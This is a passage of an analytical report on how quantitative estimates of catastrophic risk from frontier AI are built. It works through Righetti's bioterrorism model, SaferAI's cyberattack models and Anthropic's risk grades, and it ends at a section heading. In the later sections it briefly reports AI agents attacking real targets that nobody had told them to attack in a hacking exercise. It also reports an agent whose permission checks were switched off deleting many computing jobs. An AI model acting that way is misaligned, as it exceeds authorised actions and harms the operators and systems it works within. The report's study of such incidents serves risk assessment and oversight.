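# Modelling choices in quantitative estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

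## What a numeric risk estimate for frontier AI is, and where its makers have choices

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A quantitative estimate of catastrophic risk from such a model is a number or range for how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster and how bad the disaster would be. A developer can use the estimate to decide whether to release the model. A regulator can compare it with a numeric limit on estimated risk, such as a maximum yearly probability or number of expected deaths. There is no long record of AI-enabled catastrophes to estimate the risk from, so analysts have to build the estimate from assumptions.

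Other industries have used numeric risk limits for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers in those industries know what each part of the machine is for and can test many parts until they fail. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint showing what each part does.

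### The formula

Safety engineers usually describe a risk by what can happen, how likely it is and how severe the consequences would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take this triplet of scenario, likelihood and severity from a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick and apply it to AI. For deliberate misuse the scenario is a threat pathway, meaning a specified route from an AI system to harm, with its actor, means and target. Yearly expected harm is then a sum over pathways:

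$$H = \sum_i A_i \times N_i \times P_i \times D_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the number of actors who might try pathway $i$, $N_i$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P_i$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D_i$ is the average damage from a success. The analyst computes the sum twice, once for a world with the AI system and once for a world without it. The risk in the world without it is the baseline, and the increase over the baseline is the uplift. Analysts also use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's ability to cause harm.

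An example with invented numbers and a single pathway:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1% |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 300 |

Expected deaths triple even though no factor more than doubles, because the factors multiply. Errors and judgement calls also multiply. Suppose an honest analyst could halve or double each of the four figures in the right-hand column and remain consistent with the evidence. Halving them all gives about 19 expected deaths a year, and doubling them all gives 4,800. If a regulator had set a limit of 100, halving any two would bring the estimate under it, to 75.

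Expected deaths also don't show how likely a disaster is or how many people it would kill. A 3% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths and a 0.03% yearly chance of a million deaths both come to 300 expected deaths a year. A limit on expected deaths treats the two risks the same, but under a limit on the yearly probability of any attack that kills more than 50 people, the first is a hundred times worse.

The simple product multiplies the average of each factor, which gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. They are often related. For example, the actors most likely to succeed may also try most often. Analysts can split the actors into classes, estimate the risk from each class and add the results, but Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. At least two published models put numbers into some version of this formula,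 one of them for bioterrorism.

### Why a capability threshold is something else

Most developers currently manage risk with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The developer judges from tests whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a typical example. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon ("CB-1"), but that it could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one ("CB-2").

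Such a finding is evidence about $P_i$ in the formula, and perhaps about $A_i$, since a helpful model may increase the number of people able to try. It does not show how many people want to try, how often they would, how many people would die, or whether safeguards would stop the attempts. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". Two models with identical scores can pose very different risks if one is protected by filters and account checks and anyone can download the other.

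In the autumn of 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger that AI systems might automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that, days later, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. Both statements can be true, but they show that even a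 threshold decision, which needs no probabilities, can depend on what the company chooses to count.

### Degrees of freedom

The idea that such choices can decide a result comes from psychology. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn published *False-Positive Psychology*, a paper on "researcher degrees of freedom", their term for the decisions about collecting and analysing data that a researcher makes along the way and seldom reports. They simulated experiments in which there was no real effect and let the researcher choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, include gender as an extra variable, and drop one of the experimental conditions, all of which are common practices. A test that should have produced a false positive 5% of the time produced one 61% of the time. They also ran a real experiment and, by making similar choices,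 reached the false conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that the usual guarantee against false positives can fail even when a researcher doesn't cheat or search through many analyses. It fails if the researcher runs a single reasonable analysis but would have chosen another, equally reasonable one had the data been different.

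The analogy is loose because a risk estimate has no significance test to corrupt, but an analyst's choices can still depend on the results. An analyst whose first result is far above a limit will look hard for overly pessimistic assumptions, but has less reason to look for overly optimistic ones if the result is below it. Published estimates will therefore drift downwards, even if each revision is an improvement.

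The error also takes longer to correct through experience than it does in psychology, where someone can repeat the experiment. In the invented example, the yearly probability of a successful attack is about 1% without AI and 3% with it. The probability of ten years without an attack is then about 90% without AI and 74% with it, so a decade without an attack would be only weak evidence about which yearly figure is right.

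A modelling degree of freedom, then, is a choice in building an estimate that the evidence leaves open and that can change the result. An AI risk estimate requires at least these, roughly in this order:

1. Which threat pathways to put into the sum.
2. What to allow for unmodelled pathways, the routes to harm, known or unknown, that the estimate does not include. Allowing nothing amounts to assuming that they carry no risk.
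3. What to use as the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models among the comparisons that developers make.
4. How to break an attack into a chain of conditional steps, in which each step gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones happened.
5. Whom to ask for the probabilities that no data supply, and how to merge their answers. A structured procedure for obtaining such judgements from people is an expert elicitation.
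6. How much safeguard credit to give, meaning the fraction by which the analyst reduces the estimate because protections are assumed to prevent misuse.
7. How to divide the risk. Absolute risk is the whole risk that runs through a model or developer, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the part that would disappear if that one model or developer were gone and all else stayed, and it can be close to zero when a rival offers something similar.
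8. What to report: expected deaths or a probability, per model or per year, a single figure or a range.

A specification is one complete set of these choices, and it yields one estimate. With only three defensible options for each of the eight choices, there are 6,561 specifications. A developer usually publishes one estimate, but an analyst could compute all of them, as in a multiverse analysis.

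### Limits and grades in December 2026

Neither the European Union nor California sets a binding numeric limit on the probability or expected harm of an AI catastrophe, and the leading developers' known frameworks do not set one either. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the companies' cyber thresholds in January 2026 and found that they mostly describe capabilities. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Meta instead ties its thresholds to outcomes, such as automated attacks on well-defended networks. They note that there is still no authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

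Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to model systemic risks and estimate their probability and severity, though the estimates may be qualitative. They also define their own risk tiers as acceptance criteria. These tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The Code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, but the company must justify why it finds the risk acceptable and include a safety margin.

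California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model's escape from its developer's control. The law sets numeric thresholds for severity but not for likelihood, which it describes only as "foreseeable and material".

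Proposals for US federal law follow the same pattern. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put a draft bill to Congress under which the government could block a model only when at least 50 people are at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or at least $1 billion of property is at risk. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would have an agency act on a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm (Anthropic, 2026). A rival proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), calls for common hazard levels, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards for each.

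Anthropic's policy has moved away from a fixed ceiling on risk. The company used to promise that it would reduce the absolute risk of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if a cautious developer pauses alone, it may leave frontier development to careless ones. It committed instead to publishing regular risk reports with an overall assessment of each major threat.

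Those assessments are expressed in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk "very low" for automated research and "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by AI models and known types of chemical and biological weapon. For novel weapons, the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report used "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and explicitly not in SB 53's sense. Its ratings therefore cannot be compared with ratings of the risk of incidents with 50 victims.

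In August 2026 Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful goals of its own, from "very low" to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In its September system card, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A numeric estimate could give a best guess and, separately, a range for the uncertainty around it, whereas a one-word grade combines them. In the August report Anthropic also revised its February verdict, having found that its bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

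Words are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states in its headings that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In plain English, "very unlikely" might mean anything from 1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" anything from 55% to 75%. The chance of such misalignment with unmitigated harm would then be between 0.25% and 2.25%, a ninefold range. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a regular reader of these documents, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that judgements about whether a new model crosses a threshold are "a function of vibes", but adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

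The case for numeric limits is that they expose disagreement. Two analysts who both describe a risk as "low" may not notice that their estimates differ a hundredfold, but they would notice if one wrote 1 in 1,000 and the other wrote 1 in 100,000. Numbers also allow comparison between models, between years and with other hazards. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that people can tell when they are getting close to one.

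The case against using numbers is that they invite false precision. Freese (2026) argues in *The Threshold Problem* that they also make a political decision about what risks other people must live with look like a calculation. A limit also gives estimators a target, and with eight or more open choices, they have many ways to adjust the estimate to meet it.

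## Two published risk models, step by step

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how likely a lone attacker is to cause an epidemic and how much AI could raise that likelihood. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, uses his model to try to turn the results of AI companies' biology tests into an estimate of risk.

Righetti's model covers only epidemics caused by lone attackers. He defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, who takes no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. An epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

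### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others. For each group $g$ he estimates four parameters:

- $A$, the number of people who could afford the equipment
- $L$, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
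- $O$, the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, where they would face practical obstacles and the police
- $R$, the share who would try in a given year

Two more parameters apply to everyone: $E$, the probability that a release grows into an epidemic, and $D$, the number of deaths if it does.

$$\text{Expected deaths per year} = \Big(\sum_g A_g \times L_g \times O_g \times R_g\Big) \times E \times D$$

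This is a version of the general formula for yearly harm. $A \times R$ is the number of attempts, and $L \times O \times E$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

Righetti computes the result once for today and once for a future in which AI has crossed two capability thresholds. AI crosses the "Lab Coach" threshold if a randomised trial finds that it raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. It crosses the "Ops Coach" threshold if expert judges give the attack plans that graduates write with its help an average score of 7 out of 9. His central values are as follows, with an arrow where AI changes them:

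| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| $L$, laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| $O$, operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| $R$, attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In both cases $E$ is 20% and $D$ is 2.5 million.

Righetti's summary table mislabels $O$ as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". In the body of the report he defines it as the share who succeed, which fits his totals far better. If 67% of PhDs and 26% of the rest were caught, about 306,000 people could carry out an attack today and the yearly probability of an epidemic with AI would be 2.7%, but he reports 89,000 people and 1.05%.

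The multiplication is easiest to follow for one group. Of 20 million STEM graduates, 1% could make the virus, which is 200,000 people. Of these, 26% would overcome the practical obstacles, which leaves 52,000. At 0.03 attempts per million people, they would release a virus 0.0016 times a year, or about once in 640 years. The same steps for all three groups give:

| Expected releases per year | Today | With AI |
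|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.0060 | 0.0121 |
| STEM graduates | 0.0016 | 0.0343 |
| Others | 0.0005 | 0.0104 |
| Total | 0.0081 | 0.0568 |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic (total × 20%) | 0.16% | 1.14% |

Righetti's published figures for the risk are 0.15% today and 1.05% with AI, a sevenfold rise. PhDs account for about three quarters of today's risk, although STEM graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, STEM graduates account for 60% of the risk.

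Only part of the rise comes from the capability that the laboratory trial would measure. On its own, the ten-point gain among STEM graduates would raise the probability from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that an AI this helpful would double the success rate of PhDs, which raises the probability to 0.59%, and increase that of the third group tenfold, which raises it to 0.69%. He then doubles the share of people without PhDs who try, because better odds may attract more of them, and the probability reaches 1.14%. These additional assumptions are plausible, but they more than double the estimate.

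Crossing the "Ops Coach" threshold, by contrast, changes nothing in the table. Righetti assumes that the people whom AI newly enables to make a virus would be less capable on average than those who can already make one, and that AI's help with planning would roughly offset this. If a model crossed only the "Lab Coach" threshold, an analyst would presumably have to lower $O$, but there is no direct data on how much.

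### How good the evidence is for each parameter

Righetti rates the available evidence as high for $A$ and $D$, medium for $O$, and low for $L$, $R$ and $E$. For $A$, he could scale up US data on degrees and wealth to the world. For $D$, he used the death tolls of natural epidemics, but it is unclear how much weight to give the very worst ones. In most of the sources he compared, the average epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people. Excluding epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

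The least certain parameter is probably $R$, the share of people who would try. Righetti counted past terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could, which suggested about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year. A comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents suggested about 0.1 per million. Forecasters in a separate survey gave much higher figures, some of which he thought unreasonable. He settled on 0.3 per million for PhDs, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 3. Varying $R$ alone across that range would move today's yearly probability of an epidemic from about 0.05% to 1.2%. At the top of the range, today's risk would exceed his central estimate for the world with AI.

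Smaller judgements also affect the results. Righetti derives $E$ by multiplying three rough probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%, and rounding the product from 16% to about 20%. For $O$, he writes that he raised the success rate of less expert attackers to 50% because anyone who can make a virus is probably unusually capable, but he uses 26% in his tables. With 50%, the yearly probability in the AI scenario would be about 2.0%.

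### How a simulation turns ranges into a result

Because most of the parameters are so uncertain, Righetti gives each one a range and combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each parameter, with more likely values picked more often, and multiplies the values to get one possible result. Righetti ran this 100,000 times, with new values each time. The median is the middle result when all the results are sorted from lowest to highest, and the 90% range is what remains after removing the lowest and highest 5%.

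The median rose from 2,000 expected deaths a year today (90% range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 with AI (1,200 to 305,000). Eleven outside reviewers arrived at similar or somewhat lower figures. In a scenario where AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, the median was 52,000.

These ranges describe uncertainty about the long-run average number of deaths per year, not how much deaths would vary from year to year. On the central estimate with AI, about 99 years in 100 would have no such epidemic, and the remaining one would have a very large number of deaths. The simulation combines the analyst's ranges but adds no evidence, so if those ranges are too narrow, the resulting range will be too.

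Righetti's range for $D$ runs from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and he assumes a lognormal distribution, in which a value more than ten times the median is as likely as a value less than one tenth of it. The median is therefore 1 million, which is ten times the lower end of the range and one tenth of the upper end. The mean is about 2.7 million, because a few enormous epidemics pull it up. Multiplying 1.05% by the median gives 10,500 deaths, which is closer to the published simulated median of 14,000 than the roughly 26,000 obtained by multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million.

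Multiplying the means of independent quantities gives the mean of the product, and multiplying the medians of independent lognormal quantities gives the median of the product. Righetti's 0.3 attempts per million PhDs is a median, but his 2.5 million deaths is close to a mean, so their product is neither. Adding the medians for the three groups also doesn't give the median for all three together.

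The difference between the mean and the median matters under a numeric limit. A limit on expected deaths is naturally a limit on the mean, since the mean reflects how bad the worst cases are. Righetti's 14,000 is the median of many possible values for expected deaths. If those values are roughly lognormal, their mean is about 60,000 to 80,000. Under a limit of 50,000 expected deaths a year, the same simulation would pass if the developer reported the median and fail if it reported the mean. The median is defensible because the mean depends heavily on the extreme draws, which are the least understood, but if the limit doesn't specify which to use, the developer can choose.

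### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI and outside collaborators applied a similar approach to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for a different kind of attack, and measured harm in dollars per year. A companion paper sets out the general method. There Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

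1. Choose the scenarios. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, after filters for realism, past frequency and expected effect of AI.
2. Break each scenario into four risk factors, the same four as in the general formula for yearly harm. The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of the steps in an attack.
3. Estimate the baseline from crime statistics, case studies and expert review.
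4. Choose indicators of what AI can do.
5. Estimate how each risk factor changes as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of yearly losses.

The indicators are two sets of test tasks, or benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the analysts ordered by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The analysts picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked estimators what value every risk factor would have if that task were the hardest an AI could solve. The answers link a test score to a risk, so an analyst can look up the estimate for a new model or a hypothetical future one.

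SaferAI combines these links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. For each box, the analyst states how likely its possible values are, given the values of the boxes that point to it. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the steps of the attack and the damage, so entering a score changes the estimates for all of these.

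An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI can solve a hard benchmark task. If it can, an attacker using it has a 60% chance of getting through the first step of an attack and a 50% chance of getting through the second. If it can't, the chances are 30% and 20%. The chance of getting through both steps is then either 30% or 6%, which averages to 18%. An analyst who averaged each step separately would get 45% and 35%, which multiply to about 16%. This figure is lower because averaging each step separately ignores the fact that a capable AI makes both steps easier at once.

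SaferAI then runs a Monte Carlo simulation through the network. All the values in each draw come from a single estimator, so one person's pessimistic answers don't cancel out against another's optimistic ones.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, raised risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. No single factor drove the increases across all scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

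In two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the estimators thought AI tools might mislead these attackers or slow them down, though they acknowledged that top state hackers could probably limit the problem. The second is statistical. The estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for the world with AI than for the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same.

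The size of this effect can be surprising. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. Suppose that the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $20 million. The mean is about $4.1 million. Now suppose an estimator judges that with AI the damage would most likely be $1.2 million, within a range from $0.8 million to $2 million. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen to about $1.3 million. Nobody in this example believes that AI makes a typical attack less harmful. The estimator was merely more confident than whoever set the baseline.

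Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They call the results illustrative and recommend them only for relative and directional comparisons, for example to decide which defences to strengthen first. Even these comparisons may be unreliable for the two scenarios in which the risk fell, because the direction of the change depends partly on how wide a range the estimators gave.

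### Where each model relies on judgement

The models differ most in how they get from a test of AI to a change in risk. Righetti's "Lab Coach" threshold requires a trial in which people attempt the relevant laboratory work, so the trial's result would go almost directly into $L$. Such trials are slow and expensive, and each covers only the AI system the participants used.

Benchmarks are cheap to run and work for any model, but someone then has to judge what success on a benchmark task implies about crime. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, the manipulation of people on which phishing depends, so SaferAI's indicators provide little direct evidence about the scenario with its largest estimated increase. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates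 as five different cybersecurity experts.

The models also differ in how they treat connections between factors. More people should attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed. Righetti includes this effect by hand when he doubles $R$, which produces the final increase in his result, from 0.69% to 1.14%. When he varied the parameters for STEM graduates one at a time, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year with laboratory success raised to 10%, and below 33,000 with the share who try raised to one per million. Raising both together took it above 100,000. SaferAI asks its estimators how AI would change the number of attackers, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that the model does not link that number to the probability of success. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risk where rare, extreme losses make up much of the total.

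Neither model's headline figures include the effect of safeguards. Righetti estimates the risk before any mitigation, and SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to what the AI can do. SaferAI also leaves out new defences that potential victims might adopt in response. A developer that used either model for a release decision would have to add its own figure for safeguards and decide how to account for risks outside the chosen scenarios. Murray and colleagues point out that such a developer would want to know the effect on total cyber risk, and that covering much more of that risk accurately would take many more than nine models.

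## Choosing which threat pathways to model

No analyst can include every route from an AI system to harm in a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues published the rules they used to choose SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios, so readers can see what each rule tends to leave out.

### SaferAI's four filters

Murray and colleagues describe an attack by its actor, its target and its vector, meaning the way the attack works. The actors come from an existing scale with five levels, from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. For the targets, they sorted official US and UK lists of critical sectors into four groups:

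- organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks and hospitals
- defence, government and communications
- physical infrastructure, such as energy and water
- transport and emergency services

The six vectors were worked out with cybersecurity experts and include ransomware, data theft and the sabotage of industrial controls. Combining them with five actors and four groups of targets would give 120 combinations.

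They then favoured attacks that have been common, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and dropped near-duplicates. Of the nine scenarios that remained, six are attacks on organisations with money or data, two are sabotage of infrastructure and one is espionage. None is an attack on transport or emergency services.

Favouring common attacks is practical because the analyst needs past data to estimate a baseline. But it excludes attacks without precedent, including any that only AI makes possible. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with AI agents that had internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets that nobody had told them to attack. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary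 on the company document of the same name, reports that 17 of these actions came from Claude Mythos 5, which the institute was running without its normal safeguards. SaferAI's scale of actors, published seven months earlier, has no level for an attack that no human ordered.

The realism filter removes attacks that people can't carry out today. Murray and colleagues give the example of hobbyists, who generally can't attack critical infrastructure. But AI may matter most to people who would otherwise fail. In Righetti's central estimates, AI doubles the expected number of virus releases by biology PhDs but multiplies the number by STEM graduates by 22. Only 1% of those graduates could make a virus today, yet an analyst who excluded them as unrealistic would have left out 60% of the risk in the scenario with AI. SaferAI partly guards against this by pairing small and large targets, for both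 ransomware and infrastructure, to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

Filtering scenarios by expected uplift requires guessing the result before modelling it. SaferAI's models showed an increase in risk in seven of nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues had picked all nine because they expected an increase. The seven-in-nine figure therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse. If the guesses are right, the filter has little effect on an estimate of total uplift, because a pathway that AI doesn't affect adds nothing to it. In two of the nine scenarios, however, the models did not show the expected increase. Nobody knows how often the models' results would differ from the guesses for the rejected scenarios, because those weren't modelled. An analyst could estimate this by modelling a few rejected scenarios picked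 at random.

A small percentage increase can also be a large absolute one. Suppose one kind of fraud costs $20 billion a year and AI raises that by 5%, while a rarer attack costs $200 million a year and AI triples that. AI adds $1 billion to annual losses from the fraud and $400 million to losses from the rarer attack, but a model that includes only pathways with large percentage increases would leave out the fraud.

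Dropping near-duplicate scenarios saves work and doesn't distort comparisons between types of attack, but it can make an estimate of total harm too low. If ransomware against one kind of small firm stands in for ransomware against clinics, schools and law firms, the number of attackers has to include anyone who attacks any of these targets.

Before applying any filters, Murray and colleagues chose to count only economic harm, for simplicity, though they note that attacks on infrastructure can kill. A regulator that set its limit in deaths could not apply that limit to any of the nine results.

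### What the scope does to Righetti's result

Righetti places his bioterrorism scenario in a table of five kinds of attacker, five kinds of biological agent, four ways of obtaining the agent and four routes to harm, which makes 400 combinations. His scenario covers two of them, in which lone attackers, either experts or non-experts, make an epidemic virus themselves and release it on purpose. Many of the other 398 are far-fetched, so the count is a poor measure of how much of the risk he covers. But his definitions exclude both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, and the American anthrax letters of 2001.

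He chose epidemics because they are more likely than most other biological threats to kill over 100,000 people. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could increase their chances the most. SaferAI's realism filter is nearly the reverse, since it treats an attacker's present inability as a reason to drop the scenario. Both rules are defensible, but they would select different pathways from the same list.

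The scope choice with the largest effect in Righetti's report is whether to assume that AI also helps attackers identify viruses that are more likely to cause an epidemic. Including this capability raises the median from 14,000 expected deaths a year to about 50,000, with a 90% range from 3,000 to 984,000. It quadruples the increase over the baseline of 2,000, from 12,000 to 48,000. A developer facing a limit of 20,000 additional deaths would exceed it only if the estimate included virus discovery.

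The quality of the evidence doesn't settle whether to include it, because Righetti gives this barrier the same grade as the laboratory barrier, with medium agreement among experts and limited evidence. A developer of general-purpose chatbots might argue that specialised biological design tools are more likely to provide such help, and that the risk should be attributed to the makers of those tools. That argument is reasonable, but leaving it out for that reason removes three quarters of the increase.

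Smaller changes of scope can also matter when the result is close to a threshold. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, which he treats as the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. If he had left out the 200 million people who have neither a biology PhD nor a STEM degree, on the grounds that they are the least capable, the increase would have fallen by about a fifth, to roughly $80 billion, which is below that threshold.

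### The scope of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Some readers count four, because Anthropic grades known and novel weapons separately.

In its February report, Anthropic says it chooses threat models that combine high damage with high likelihood and give AI a clear role beyond what other technologies already make possible. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether warning signs would come too late. The company argues that focusing on a few risks will produce better safeguards than spreading its efforts over many. These criteria resemble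 SaferAI's filters, except that Anthropic allows for unprecedented attacks, such as one using a novel weapon worse than COVID-19, which would otherwise be unlikely to qualify.

The August report has no separate chapter, grade or threshold for offensive hacking. Mowshowitz finds this odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. In Anthropic's defence, the report covers only catastrophes as the company narrowly defines them, and the company manages cyber risk by other means. It kept Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists cyber operations among seven areas in which the company disrupts misuse.

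Other documents make the omission harder to defend. In its June 2026 proposal for regulation, Anthropic listed offensive cyber operations among four catastrophic risks that developers should be legally required to test for. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In August, cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its grade for misalignment. Hacking therefore affects a grade in the report if the model does it on its own initiative, but not if a criminal uses the model to do the same damage.

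Anthropic has also changed what counts within its threat models. In February, it described the danger from novel weapons as moderately resourced groups making and using weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In May, it reworded the matching threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to cover any model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to such weapons. Such a model would let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

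The new wording covers a broader range of damage than the February description, since harm comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but a narrower range of ways AI might help. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is the main scenario but worries about considering only that one. For example, a team might lack just one or two things it needs, and a model could supply them without replacing a specialist.

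Anthropic also narrowed its threat model for misalignment. The February version included innocent mistakes by AI in high-stakes situations, but according to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes. In one incident in the August report, an AI agent running with its permission checks switched off deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, which would put the incident outside the August threat model. The February and August grades therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

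The number of actors to count is also a question of scope. Mowshowitz reports that for novel weapons, Anthropic put the chance that a given actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The totals he quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher, which suggests that Anthropic counted ten actors. With 30 actors, the top of the range would be about 6% per decade instead of 2%.

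Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that the risk from all others is low. Mowshowitz's broadest objection is that a developer who has prepared for eight known dangers has learned little about how it would cope with one it did not foresee. Outside reviewers can find some of the gaps. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February argument omitted the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before being able to fully automate it.

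### Narrow scenarios and broad ones

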